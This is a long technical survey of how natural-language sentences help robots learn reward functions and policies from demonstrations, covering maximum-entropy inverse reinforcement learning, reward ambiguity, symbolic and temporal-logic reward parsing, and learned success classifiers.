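# Natural language as supervision for learning rewards and policies from demonstrations

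## Learning from demonstrations, and what a sentence can add

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a system, most often a robot, learns a behaviour from recordings of someone carrying it out. It suits tasks that people can do easily but struggle to specify, such as driving in traffic or judging how firmly to grip a wet cup. A recording contains the demonstrator's movements but not the reasons for them, and a robot that has learned the wrong reason may fail when someone rearranges the room. For well over a decade, researchers have tried to supply those reasons by pairing demonstrations with sentences. Some use the sentences to infer what the demonstrator wanted, while others train a system to map a sentence and a camera image directly to a movement.

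### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s (the positions of the robot's arm, the mug and the laptop), the robot takes an action a, and the environment's dynamics determine the probability of each next state. A policy π(a | s) is a rule or network that chooses the action from what the robot observes. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory of a task being done.

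A reward function r(s, a) scores states or actions by how well they serve the task. Adding the scores along a trajectory gives its total reward R(τ), often with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected total reward. The robot acts, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to high totals.

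All of this assumes that somebody has written the reward function. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out that turning preferences into a formula is hard and that optimisation can exploit the formula in ways its designer did not want. For instance, if a robot gets one point for every second it holds a mug upright, its best policy is never to deliver the mug. Demonstrations are a way to avoid writing the formula by hand.

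### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Behaviour cloning learns a policy directly from demonstrations. The engineer collects pairs of states and demonstrated actions, then uses supervised learning to make those actions probable under the policy by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs. The method needs no reward function, model of the dynamics or trial and error.

The weakness of behavioural cloning is that the training data cover only the states the demonstrator visited. One misaligned grasp puts the robot in a state the recordings don't cover, where its next action is likely to be worse. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, restate a 2011 bound by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. If a cloned policy errs at a rate ε in the demonstrator's own states, the bound on its expected number of mistakes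 over T steps is T²ε, up to a constant. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, T²ε is 100, so the bound does not rule out a mistake at every step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the robot runs its own policy and the expert then labels the states it reached with the right actions. This lowers the bound to Tε, or one mistake in the example, but the expert has to be available throughout training.

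These are worst cases. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that cloning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not. When cloning fails, it advises checking the data coverage and training choices before blaming supervised learning itself.

The indirect route is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be a good choice, then computes a policy from it. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem an early formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inferring the reward first helps when conditions change. As Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a cloned policy reproduces movements that suited the dynamics in the recordings,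 whereas a reward function can in principle carry over to new dynamics. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) made the same case in *From Language to Goals* for reward functions that take a sentence as input.

### The maximum entropy model

People are inconsistent, so a usable model has to allow for demonstrations that fall short of the best possible. The version on which most later work with language builds comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

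p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra point of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. The name comes from the derivation. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the demonstrator's average behaviour, as measured by a chosen list of features, and the model takes the one with the greatest entropy, that is, the one that adds no preference beyond those the features require. (Where actions have random outcomes, the formula also multiplies in the probabilities of those outcomes, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on the demonstrator's choices.)

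It matters that the model divides probability among whole trajectories. If there are three equally good routes from A to B, and two share their first road, the model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that divides probability separately at each junction would give one half to the route that doesn't share a road and one quarter to each of the others, even though all three are equally good.

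Learning means adjusting the reward's parameters θ, which may be a few weights or all the connections of a neural network, to make the demonstrations as probable as possible:

maximise the average over demonstrations of log p(τ) = R(τ) − log Z

The first term rewards the demonstrated trajectory. The second prevents the learner from succeeding by raising the reward of everything at once. The gradient, the direction in which to change θ, has a simple form:

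gradient = Σ [ d(s, a) − v(s, a) ] ∇r(s, a)

The sum runs over states and actions; d(s, a) is how often the demonstrator took action a in state s, v(s, a) is how often the best policy for the current reward would do so, and ∇r(s, a) is how the reward changes with a small change in θ. The "best" policy maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, so it spreads its choices in the way the formula for p(τ) describes. Each update raises the reward where the demonstrator goes more often than the current policy and lowers it where the demonstrator goes less often. Learning stops when the two sets of frequencies match or differ only in ways the reward function cannot represent.

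Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a map of more than 300,000 road segments. Given a trip's start and destination, the learned model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route driven, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route. The model needed each trip's destination as input, which is easy to get for a taxi trip because it is where the trip ends. A recording of a robot arm in a kitchen rarely shows the goal so clearly, but an accompanying sentence can state it.

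Z and v(s, a) are hard to compute. With four actions and twenty steps, there are 4²⁰ action sequences, about a trillion, which is too many to enumerate. Ziebart and colleagues instead used dynamic programming. A backward pass computes, for each state, the sum of exponentiated rewards over everything that could follow. A forward pass then propagates the starting probabilities through the resulting policy to compute the expected visits. This amounts to planning with the current θ, so each gradient step requires solving a new planning problem.

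Solving planning problems in an inner loop is tolerable on a small grid with known dynamics. When the dynamics are unknown or there are too many states to tabulate, each planning problem becomes a separate reinforcement learning run, and Fu and colleagues call this nesting computationally intractable. Language multiplies the work because each new instruction can define a new task that needs its own plan. Behaviour cloning has no inner loop, which largely explains why it has been easier to scale.

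### One demonstration, several rewards

A second difficulty with IRL, which more computing does not solve, is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated one. Some of this reward ambiguity is harmless, such as when doubling every reward leaves the best path unchanged. It is harmful when reward functions explain the demonstration equally well but differ in which actions they make optimal next.

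A small example makes it concrete; its setting comes from Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*. A robot arm carries a mug across a table with a person and a laptop nearby. It can take four paths, and two yes/no features describe them: whether the path stays close to the human, and whether it stays far from the laptop. The reward is a weight for the first feature plus a weight for the second, each counted only if the path has the feature. The demonstrator takes the path that has both. Under the maximum entropy model, three candidate pairs of weights give these probabilities:

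| Path | Weights (2, 0): only the human matters | Weights (0, 2): only the laptop matters | Weights (1, 1): both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Close to the human only | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Far from the laptop only | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Both features (demonstrated) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The demonstrated path has probability e²/(2e² + 2) = 0.44 whether the demonstrator cared only about the human or only about the laptop, so the recording cannot show which is true. For a fixed total weight of 2, the best fit is (1, 1), which puts weight on both features and gives the path probability e²/(e + 1)² = 0.53.

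The gradient leads to the same place. Starting from weights of zero, all four paths are equally probable, so the current policy has each feature half the time while the demonstrator has each feature always. Both weights therefore rise by the same amount, at this step and at every later one. (Left alone they would rise for ever, since larger weights keep pushing the probability of the demonstrated path towards 1; some cap or penalty on their size has to stop them.)

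The learner has given weight to a feature the demonstrator may not have cared about, but this hardly matters while the table stays as it is, because weights of (1, 1) still make the demonstrated path the best one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this observation. Their learner performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward.

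If the person sits down at the laptop, only two paths remain, one close to both and one far from both. A robot with weights (2, 0) takes the near path with probability 0.88, and one with weights (0, 2) takes the far path with probability 0.88. A robot with the best-fitting weights, (1, 1), takes each path with probability 0.5, so if the demonstrator was worried about coffee on the keyboard, it chooses the wrong path half the time.

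More demonstrations can help, depending on which ones they are. Ten more recordings of the same path at the same table would not help distinguish (2, 0) from (0, 2), because that path is equally likely under both. A less consistent demonstrator would be more informative, since according to the model, someone who cared only about the laptop would sometimes pass far from the person as well. One recording at the rearranged table is much more useful than the ten repeats. If the demonstrator takes the far path there, the two recordings together have probability 0.39 under (0, 2), 0.27 under (1, 1) and 0.05 under (2, 0).

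In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied demonstrators who follow the entropy-regularised policy that the model assumes. They showed that even perfect knowledge of such a policy in one environment leaves the reward undetermined, but that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the conditions under which the expert demonstrates. In their experiments, this produced an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. Someone still has to change the environment and bring the expert back, and in robotics each demonstration requires a skilled operator.

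The other way to settle the weights is to say "stay away from the laptop". These five words pick out (0, 2) without a second recording, provided the learner assumes that the person doesn't matter because the sentence doesn't mention them. The learner would misunderstand a demonstrator who cared about both but thought only the laptop worth mentioning.

### Three jobs for a sentence

*Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robot manipulation, sorts methods by the role language plays in the robot's control loop. Its four categories are language for evaluating states, language for conditioning a policy, language for planning and reasoning, and models that handle vision, language and action together. For learning from demonstrations, it is more useful to ask what information a sentence gives about the recorded demonstration.

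Most often the sentence names the task. "Bring the mug to the person" accompanies the demonstration during training, and afterwards a user gives a similar sentence to get a similar behaviour. The sentence ℓ becomes an extra input, so the learner fits a language-conditioned policy π(a | s, ℓ) or a language-conditioned reward r(s, a, ℓ). Demonstrations of many tasks can then train one network, which may handle instructions that were not in its training data. But naming the task need not reduce the ambiguity within it. Even if everyone at the mug table agreed that the instruction was to bring the mug, (2, 0) and (0, 2) would still be tied.

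A sentence can also describe what happened in a recording, such as "the arm went round the laptop and put the mug down by the person". A description written after the fact is called a hindsight annotation, and it can be added to any recording, even one in which nobody was attempting a particular task. Recordings paired with these descriptions can train a success classifier, a model that predicts whether a state or a change of state satisfies a sentence, and its output can then serve as a reward. They can also train a policy, with the description used as the instruction. However, an accurate description may not capture why the demonstrator acted. In this example, the demonstrator may not have cared whether the mug ended up by the person.

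A third use of language is to indicate which features matter, as "Stay away from the laptop" does. In the example, the sentence directly reduces reward ambiguity by ruling out candidate rewards that were consistent with the recording, rather than by adding an input or a label. The value of a sentence is also easiest to state for this use, as the number of extra demonstrations that would have resolved the same ambiguity. The uses can overlap. Hwang and colleagues observe that one instruction can both specify the preference a robot should follow and indicate which parts of the state are relevant to it, and that a learner that uses language only as an input wastes the information about relevance.

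### Sentences from programs and sentences from people

Much of the evidence in this field comes from template language, sentences that a program generates from a fixed grammar. Fu and colleagues call their commands natural language, but produced them by inserting object and place names into "go to X" and "move X to Y". They deliberately left out step-by-step directions such as "turn left", which would have revealed the plan. Hwang and colleagues likewise generated the instructions for their simulated experiments from the preferences they had programmed in.

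Templates are a reasonable choice for an experiment because they generate sentences for free and the researcher knows exactly what each sentence means. A failure therefore suggests a problem with the learning method rather than annotation errors. But templates cannot test whether a system handles the ways people actually write, such as using synonyms, misspelling words, leaving out objects, or putting two requests in one sentence. A policy that consistently follows "go to the cup" may have learned little more than to link each noun to a fixed behavior.

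Generating the sentences in a simulator hides the work of describing demonstrations. The program that writes "go to the cup" can look up where the cup is and check that the demonstration ended there. With recordings from a real kitchen, a person, or a model trained on what people wrote, has to watch and supply the sentence.

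## Sentences mapped to symbolic reward functions (from 2012)

A simulator that tracks where a cup is can compute a reward from its location, such as 1 if the cup is in the sink and −1 if it isn't. The first systems to learn rewards from sentences and demonstrations used rewards of this kind. A programmer wrote a set of yes/no tests about objects, and the learner had to infer which combination of tests a sentence referred to.

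Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions*, worked in a simulated grid called Cleanup World, where an agent moves between coloured rooms and pushes toys around. They described each state as a list of objects with attributes, and wrote tests, or predicates, such as toyIn(toy, room), isStar(toy) and isGreen(room). The reward for "push the star to the green room" is then:

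R = 1 if some toy t and some room r satisfy isStar(t), isGreen(r) and toyIn(t, r); otherwise R = −1

The formula doesn't refer to a particular toy or room, so it applies in any grid that has toys and rooms. Researchers call such a reward "lifted". A reward that specified room 1 would send the star to the wrong place whenever the green room wasn't room 1.

### Which words go with which reward

The 2012 design combined a grammar-based parser, IRL and a module for generalising tasks. It was unfinished when the paper appeared, so the results come from a simplified version called Model 0. Model 0 trains on pairs of an instruction S_i and a trajectory T_i. It estimates which reward R_j each pair illustrates, and how likely each word is to appear in an instruction for that reward. Either would be easy to estimate given the other, so the algorithm alternates between them using expectation–maximisation.

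The E-step holds the word probabilities fixed and computes how probable each reward is for each pair:

z_ji = Pr(R_j | S_i, T_i) ∝ Pr(R_j) × Pr(T_i | R_j) × ∏ Pr(w | R_j)

The product runs over the words w in the sentence. To compute Pr(T_i | R_j), the learner uses planning to find the value of every action under R_j and assumes that the demonstrator chose each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value.

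Suppose the agent in a demonstration goes out of its way to reach the star, then pushes it into the green room. The detour wastes steps if the reward is for the agent being in the green room, but makes sense if it is for the star being there. If the trajectory has probability 0.01 under the star reward and 0.0001 under the agent reward, and the words don't yet favour either, z is 0.99 for the star reward.

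The M-step holds z fixed and re-estimates the words:

Pr(w | R_j) ∝ (ε + Σ z_ji over the sentences containing w) / (ε + Σ N_i z_ji over all sentences)

N_i is the number of words in sentence i, and the small constant ε keeps a word that never occurred with a reward from having probability zero. If "push" often appears with demonstrations that look like star deliveries, its probability under the star reward rises, and the next E-step can use the word as evidence for that reward. Training therefore doesn't require sentences labeled with their rewards. After training, the agent scores a new sentence under each reward by multiplying the word probabilities, then picks the highest-scoring reward and plans with it.

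Babeş-Vroman and colleagues trained Model 0 on six sentences, three for taking the star to the green room and three for going to the green room. They had already run IRL to get a reward function for each task, which left the algorithm to match words to rewards. They then gave it two new commands:

| New command | Score under "star in green room" | Score under "agent in green room" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
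| Go to green room | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Right |
| Go with the star to green | 8.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.10 × 10⁻⁵ | Wrong: the agent leaves the star behind |

The correct reward scores about 480 times higher than the wrong one for "Go to green room", but the wrong one scores about 25 times higher for "Go with the star to green". Multiplying word probabilities ignores order and grammar, so shuffling the words of the misread command would not change its score. The paper attributes the error to the word "go", whose frequency in the training sentences had too much influence.

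Two test sentences can show that the mechanism works but not how often. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation that covers the same experiment, reports that about a third of the instructions from crowdworkers were badly malformed or inappropriate. The six training sentences came from a hand-picked subset and were simplified by keeping only the last verb and cutting irrelevant parts.

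### Translating commands into predicates

The next version replaced the word counts with machine translation. *Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014) combined a probabilistic model of tasks with two alternative language models and tested them on commands from a user study. *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, 2014), a workshop paper, explains the task model in detail with a small example.

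A robot is in a home with a red, a green and a blue room, and with a yellow and a blue chair. The designer has supplied two lifted tasks, "take an object to a room" and "go to a room". Filling in the blanks gives two chairs times three rooms, plus three rooms to visit, or nine possible tasks. For the command "take the yellow chair to the red room", the robot has to recover the lifted task blockInRoom(?o, ?r) and the constraints isYellow(?o) and isRed(?r), which together pick out one of the nine. With e for the English command, s for the starting state, l for a lifted task, t for a task with its blanks filled and c for the constraints, the probability of each task is:

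Pr(t | e, s) ∝ Σ_l Pr(l | s) Pr(t | s, l) Σ_c Pr(c | s, l, t) Pr(e | l, c)

All the factors except the last are uniform over whatever the room layout permits. The last, Pr(e | l, c), is the probability of the English command given the lifted task and its constraints. To compute it, the program writes the task and constraints as a string, "blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room", and treats the string as a sentence in a foreign language. It then applies IBM Model 2, a statistical translation model from the early 1990s. The model has one table for which word translates which, and another for which position in one sentence corresponds to which position in the other. The second table gives it some information about word order, which Model 0 lacked.

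Demonstrations train the translation tables. A planner computes the best behaviour for each candidate task, and the more closely the demonstration matches that behaviour, the more probable it is under that task. The tables are then trained on every candidate string paired with the English sentence, with each candidate weighted by its probability. IRL here means choosing from a short list of tasks, so the learner solves one planning problem per candidate instead of one per gradient step, and the reward is ambiguous only among tasks the designer thought of.

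*Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015) showed that the learned model carried over to new environments and to a robot whose actions differed from those used in training. This works because the reward refers to chairs and rooms, not to actions. A robot that drives and turns can plan for the same reward as a simulated agent that steps north, south, east or west, provided both have the same predicates.

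The workshop paper also describes an attempt to train the agent without demonstrations, motivated by the time and skill it takes to steer a robot by hand. A trainer gave a command, then rewarded or punished the agent's actions as it carried out its best guess at the task, and each signal shifted the probabilities of the candidate tasks. One of the researchers trained the agent on seven commands, and it interpreted four correctly without correction. One of the four was probably luck. In the other three, there was only one object to move, so the agent mainly needed to know the colour of the room.

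Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017), in *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*, tested translation under harder conditions. Crowdworkers watched videos of ten tasks in Cleanup World and gave 3,047 commands at three levels of detail, from counted steps to "Go to the green room". Each command was paired with the reward function of its video, so the models were trained by supervised learning, with no IRL. IBM Model 2 found the right reward function for 27 per cent of commands, a neural network that ignored word order for 36 per cent, and a recurrent network, which reads the words in sequence, for 80 per cent.

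The 27 per cent somewhat understates the 2015 system's performance, because the comparison left out the task and behaviour models that had helped it exclude improbable readings. The jump from 36 to 80 per cent is better evidence, since the two networks differ mainly in that one reads the words in order. It gives a rough measure of the flaw that Model 0 had shown with a single sentence.

Some of the remaining errors were in the commands themselves. Some people described pushing a chair as a series of compass directions and never mentioned the chair, which made the command nearly identical to one for walking to the same room. The robot in the videos faced south, and some annotators called that direction north, so the network mapped 31 per cent of the commands for north to south.

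### Building a reward from its parts

Arumugam and colleagues' networks picked a reward from a fixed list, so they could not follow "go to the room that the block is in" unless that reward was on the list. In 2018, Williams, Gopalan and colleagues instead built the reward from the sentence itself in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*.

Their parser uses a combinatory categorial grammar. Each dictionary entry pairs a word with a grammatical category and a fragment of logic, and the categories determine how neighbouring fragments combine. "Green" and "block" are each a test on an object, and "green block" tests whether an object passes both. "The" triggers a search for the object that passes, and "the biggest" triggers a search for the largest one. "Go to the red chair" becomes near(the agent, the red chair), and the agent gets a reward of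 1 when that is true.

Each training sentence came with pairs of states, each with one state from before the task and one from after, but not with its correct logical form. The parser accepted a candidate meaning only if it was false before and true after in every pair. Requiring it to be false beforehand rules out expressions that are always true, which would otherwise fit every demonstration, much as a reward of zero everywhere does in ordinary IRL. Training then adjusted the parser's weights to favour readings that passed this test. For an unfamiliar word, the learner tried the meanings already in its dictionary and dropped those that produced no valid reading.

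The check needs no planner, so learning avoids the repeated planning that makes IRL slow. On 50 training commands, learning took 87 seconds, compared with 6.7 hours for a version that planned up to ten steps ahead for every candidate meaning. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.72 and 0.67 respectively, but 20 test commands are too few to show which method is more accurate.

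For the main experiment, crowdworkers saw three before-and-after pairs of one task, in different layouts, and wrote a single command to fit all three. This gave 2,211 commands for 23 tasks. Williams and colleagues removed 174 as wrong or vague, many of them apparently from people who had looked at only one pair. The parser scored an F1 of 0.82 on the cleaned data and 0.64 on the raw data. Some of that gap arose because cleaning made the test set easier by removing commands that nobody could have parsed correctly.

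The score on the cleaned data fell to 0.75 with two pairs of states per command instead of three, and to 0.71 with one pair. If the only demonstration of "go near the block" happens to end in the blue room, "be in the blue room" also passes the check. This is the same tie as in the mug table example, and a demonstration in a different layout breaks it.

### What the predicates bought and what they cost

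Williams and colleagues also trained a parser on six sentences and six pairs of states, covering "go to the green room" and "move next to the block". A real robot then carried out "go to the blue room", a command that was not in the training data. Few methods that learn from demonstrations work with only six examples. However, an expert had already listed "blue", "green" and "red" with their meanings in the parser's starting dictionary, so the parser only had to learn how a colour word fits into a command.

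Symbolic rewards are also easy to inspect. When a user told the same robot to get to the right of the block, the researchers expected it to drive round, but it took a shorter route to that position by pushing the block aside. Anyone reading the formula can see why, because nothing in it requires the block to stay where it is. People leave such conditions out of commands because they take them for granted, and this one was missing from both the sentence and the before-and-after states.

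A drawback of symbolic rewards is that someone has to write every predicate, and the robot has to be able to evaluate it. In a simulator, the robot can look up the predicate's value. For the real robot, Williams and colleagues tracked the robot and the block with motion capture. A robot in a kitchen would need a reliable detector for each predicate. If a command refers to something with no predicate, the system cannot map it to the correct reward, however many demonstrations accompany it. In 2019, Fu and colleagues avoided hand-written predicates with LC-RL, which learns the reward with a neural network.

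Rewards for reaching a goal also leave out how the robot gets there. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*, a 2017 paper that also used Cleanup World, points out that such rewards cannot directly represent commands about actions, such as walking three steps south. Williams and colleagues give "walk carefully along the river" as a command their parser cannot express. "Stay away from the laptop" has the same problem. All four paths at the mug table end with the mug delivered, so a learner that sees only the first and last states cannot tell them apart. These early systems helped with tasks that had a definite end state someone could describe in terms of objects and places.

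### Temporal logic and reward machines

A reward can keep the symbols and still cover the route if it is written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually" and "always" to ordinary predicates. The mug task becomes "eventually the mug is with the person, and always the mug is far from the laptop". Gopalan (2019), in *Learning to Ground Natural Language Instructions to Plans*, uses the example of bringing tea without spilling it, which can only be checked over the whole trajectory. The dissertation also describes learning the symbols from demonstrations and instructions instead of specifying them by hand. A mobile robot trained this way followed "Go to the end of the corridor and take a right" in a building it had not seen.

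In *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics* (2020), Wang, Ross and colleagues trained a neural parser to turn sentences into temporal-logic formulas, using only sentences and executions as training data. Each sentence came with three trajectories in different grids. A candidate formula received zero reward unless it permitted all three. If it did, its reward was the probability that a pretrained planner, given the formula, would act as the trajectories show. This probability plays the same role as Pr(T_i | R_j) in Model 0. A separate part of the network had to reconstruct the sentence, to discourage the parser from leaving half of it out of the formula.

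Six paid annotators wrote 1,000 sentences describing what the robot did, using 266 different words. In the best results, 83 per cent of the parser's formulas permitted the recorded trajectories, and the planner acted correctly on its formulas in 43 per cent of environments. The 83 per cent overstates the parser's accuracy, because a formula can permit the recorded trajectory while leaving out part of the sentence. For example, one version of the parser turned a sentence about approaching the trash can and visiting the tree into a formula that mentions only the tree.

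The parser found the correct formula for at most 9 per cent of sentences generated by a grammar, where that formula is known, compared with 91 per cent for a parser trained on the formulas. It tended to confuse "always" with "eventually", and "and" with "or". A robot that is always at the tree is also eventually at the tree, so a demonstration of the stricter command never rules out the looser one. Temporal logic can express more than goals can, so more formulas fit any given demonstration. The planner's probabilities should have separated the correct formulas from the others, but on average they were higher for the parser's formulas than for the correct ones (0.39 against 0.37), so training harder on the same objective would not have helped. Raising the number of demonstrations per sentence from three to seven did help, increasing exact matches from 2 to 14 per cent in one comparison.

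In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), Li, Klassen and colleagues use labelled trajectories to train a classifier to recognise each predicate, instead of programming the predicates. They write tasks as reward machines, small automata that use the predicates true at each step to track the task's stage and give rewards along the way. For example, "Pick up the red box, then the blue box, then the green box" needs one stage per box. The robot generates its own rewards by running the reward machine on the classifier's outputs, and learns the task by reinforcement learning.

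The training data were 350 trajectories, recorded by steering the robot by hand in a simulated room with two drawers and three boxes. No trajectory involved more than one box, yet the robot learned to pick up all three in order and succeeded every time. An imitation policy trained on the same trajectories with temporal-logic descriptions never succeeded, and neither did a model trained to predict the task's reward directly. A robot acting at random almost never lifts a box, so the method also needed a learned estimate of how close each predicate was to becoming true. Without that estimate, the method scored zero on every task in the room.

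The robot learns from these trajectories what "the red box is lifted" looks like, but not which task a user wants. The task comes from a separate English description. In a simpler gridworld, OpenAI's o3 model translated such descriptions into reward machines with no training on that environment, whereas earlier systems had to learn the translation from sentences paired with demonstrations. A hand-written function labeled the 350 trajectories by checking each predicate in the simulator. Li and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers could supply the labels for a real robot, which would move the human effort from describing tasks to marking which predicates are true in each state.

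## Reward functions trained to recognise what a sentence describes (from 2018)

Ground-Compose-Reinforce needs a classifier for each predicate and a formula to combine them. Other researchers had been trying a simpler approach since 2018, in which a single classifier takes a state and a whole sentence and outputs C(s, ℓ), the probability that the state satisfies the sentence. The reward is that probability or a yes/no version of it.

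A success classifier of this kind only has to predict whether an outcome matches a sentence, which it learns by ordinary supervised learning. It does not model the demonstrator's choices, so training it requires neither Z nor a planner in the inner loop.

A demonstration and its sentence make a positive example, but a classifier also needs negatives. If it trains on equal numbers of each, and a state s has probability p(s) among the positives and q(s) among the negatives, the best possible output for s is p(s) / (p(s) + q(s)). The classifier therefore learns whatever separates the two sets. If no negative for "the orange is in the bowl" contains a bowl, a classifier that only detects bowls will do perfectly in training, but its reward will be useless because it ignores where the orange is.

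### Negatives from the same video

*Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki, 2018) took negative examples from the demonstration itself. People wearing head-mounted cameras and microphones moved household objects and described their actions as they went. Speech recognition turned the narration into text, and each new utterance marked the start of a new demonstration. A three- to five-minute video yielded 14 to 30 demonstrations, with no separate annotation stage.

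A sentence such as "the cup is on the bottle" is false when the demonstration starts and true when it ends. Training therefore pushes the late frames' scores S above those of the early frames:

loss = Σ max(0, S(early frame, ℓ) − S(late frame, ℓ))

The loss is summed over pairs of early and late frames, and a pair adds to it only when the early frame scores higher. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would train the function to score early frames higher.) Both frames show the same cup and the same bottle, so recognising the objects does not help to rank them.

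The detector started with pretrained object detectors, which found the two things mentioned, and a module trained on labelled photographs, which scored the relation between them. It judged "in", "behind", "left" and "right" correctly in 51 per cent of simulated test images before training on 14 demonstration videos, and in 92 per cent afterwards. Training on randomly chosen negative examples from the photographs gave 50 per cent, the same as guessing, but that comparison changed the images as well as the negative examples.

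Tung and colleagues then trained a simulated arm to carry an object to a container in five moves and let go. A yes/no reward failed whenever the task took more than two moves, even when the simulator supplied the correct answer. With four directions, there are 16 sequences of two moves but 1,024 sequences of five, and an arm that never reaches the container by chance gets no information about where to go. They instead placed 3D models of the two objects in random arrangements in the simulator, kept the one the detector scored highest, and rewarded the arm for getting closer to that arrangement.

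With the objects' positions as input, the policy trained with the learned reward succeeded in 88 per cent of trials with familiar objects and 50 per cent with new ones. With the simulator's own reward, the rates were 96 and 78 per cent, so the gap was much larger for new objects.

### Negatives from the learner's own attempts

A fixed set of negatives has a gap. Reinforcement learning looks for states with high reward, and may find some that resemble nothing in the training set and that the classifier wrongly accepts. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, filled the gap with states from the learner's own current behaviour. Their method, AGILE, trains a policy and a classifier together. The positives are instructions paired with goal states g, and the negatives are instructions paired with states s that the policy recently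 visited while trying to follow them:

loss = −E[log C(g, ℓ)] − E[log(1 − C(s, ℓ))]

E is the average, over positives in the first term and negatives in the second. This is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes/no classifier. A positive example has a loss of 0.11 if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The policy earns a reward of 1 at every step where C is above 0.5. If the policy exploits a mistake in the classifier, the exploited states soon appear among the negatives and their scores fall.

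Unfortunately, the same thing happens to states in which the policy has succeeded. Suppose a fraction f of the negatives really satisfy the instruction, and are as varied as the example goal states. The best output for a goal state is then 1/(1 + f), which is 1 at the start of training, 0.67 when half the negatives are successes and 0.5, the threshold for a reward, when all of them are. If a policy keeps reaching the same few goal states, those states become more common among the negatives than among the positives, so their scores drop below 0.5 and the policy loses its reward for doing the task correctly.

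Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the negatives by their current score and discarded the top part as probable successes. In the best runs they discarded 75 per cent. Such a large share can be successes because the policy earns a reward for every step it spends in a goal state, so a good policy gets there early in its 30-step episode and stays. When they discarded less, training started faster but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps. Discarding too much is also harmful because it removes high-scoring near misses, which are the most informative negatives.

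The researchers tested AGILE in a 5 × 5 grid where an agent carries coloured blocks. The 990 instructions were formal expressions with meanings such as "put a red circle north of a blue square". AGILE succeeded in 99.5 per cent of episodes and did equally well on instructions held out of training. The best results required about 130,000 example goal states, while 8,000 were enough for a success rate of roughly 60 per cent. AGILE also learned faster than the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the classifier's early mistakes helped because they rewarded the agent for states that were nearly right.

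A program had generated those goal states from the same rules that defined the true reward, so the experiment did not save any work. A second task came closer to the intended use because nobody wrote a reward function for it. Its instructions named shapes such as a circle or a line, and about 390 million arrangements satisfied them. A generator still supplied 100,000 examples, but people judged the results and found the right shape in 58 per cent of 200 episodes. The agent succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes with four blocks on the grid and 24 per cent with eight, where blocks of the wrong colour got in its way.

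Another test is relevant to the claim that rewards transfer better than policies. After training, the researchers made red squares impossible to move, and success on instructions that mentioned them fell from 98 to 52 per cent. They then trained the policy further, using the old classifier, frozen, as the reward, and success rose to 69 per cent. The reward was still usable under the new physics, although performance did not fully recover.

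### Descriptions as a bonus for exploration

A classifier can also help when a reward already exists but comes too rarely. The standard example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with long stretches between points. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa, 2017) gave an agent a list of English instructions and let it reward itself for completing each one. The agent scored 3,500, while the best agent then posted on OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments, scored 2,500.

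Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, learned the bonus from crowdsourced descriptions. Workers watched 2,708 three-second clips of people playing the game and wrote the instructions they would give a friend to play the same way. After the researchers discarded generic and repetitive answers, 6,870 descriptions remained, including some with misspellings.

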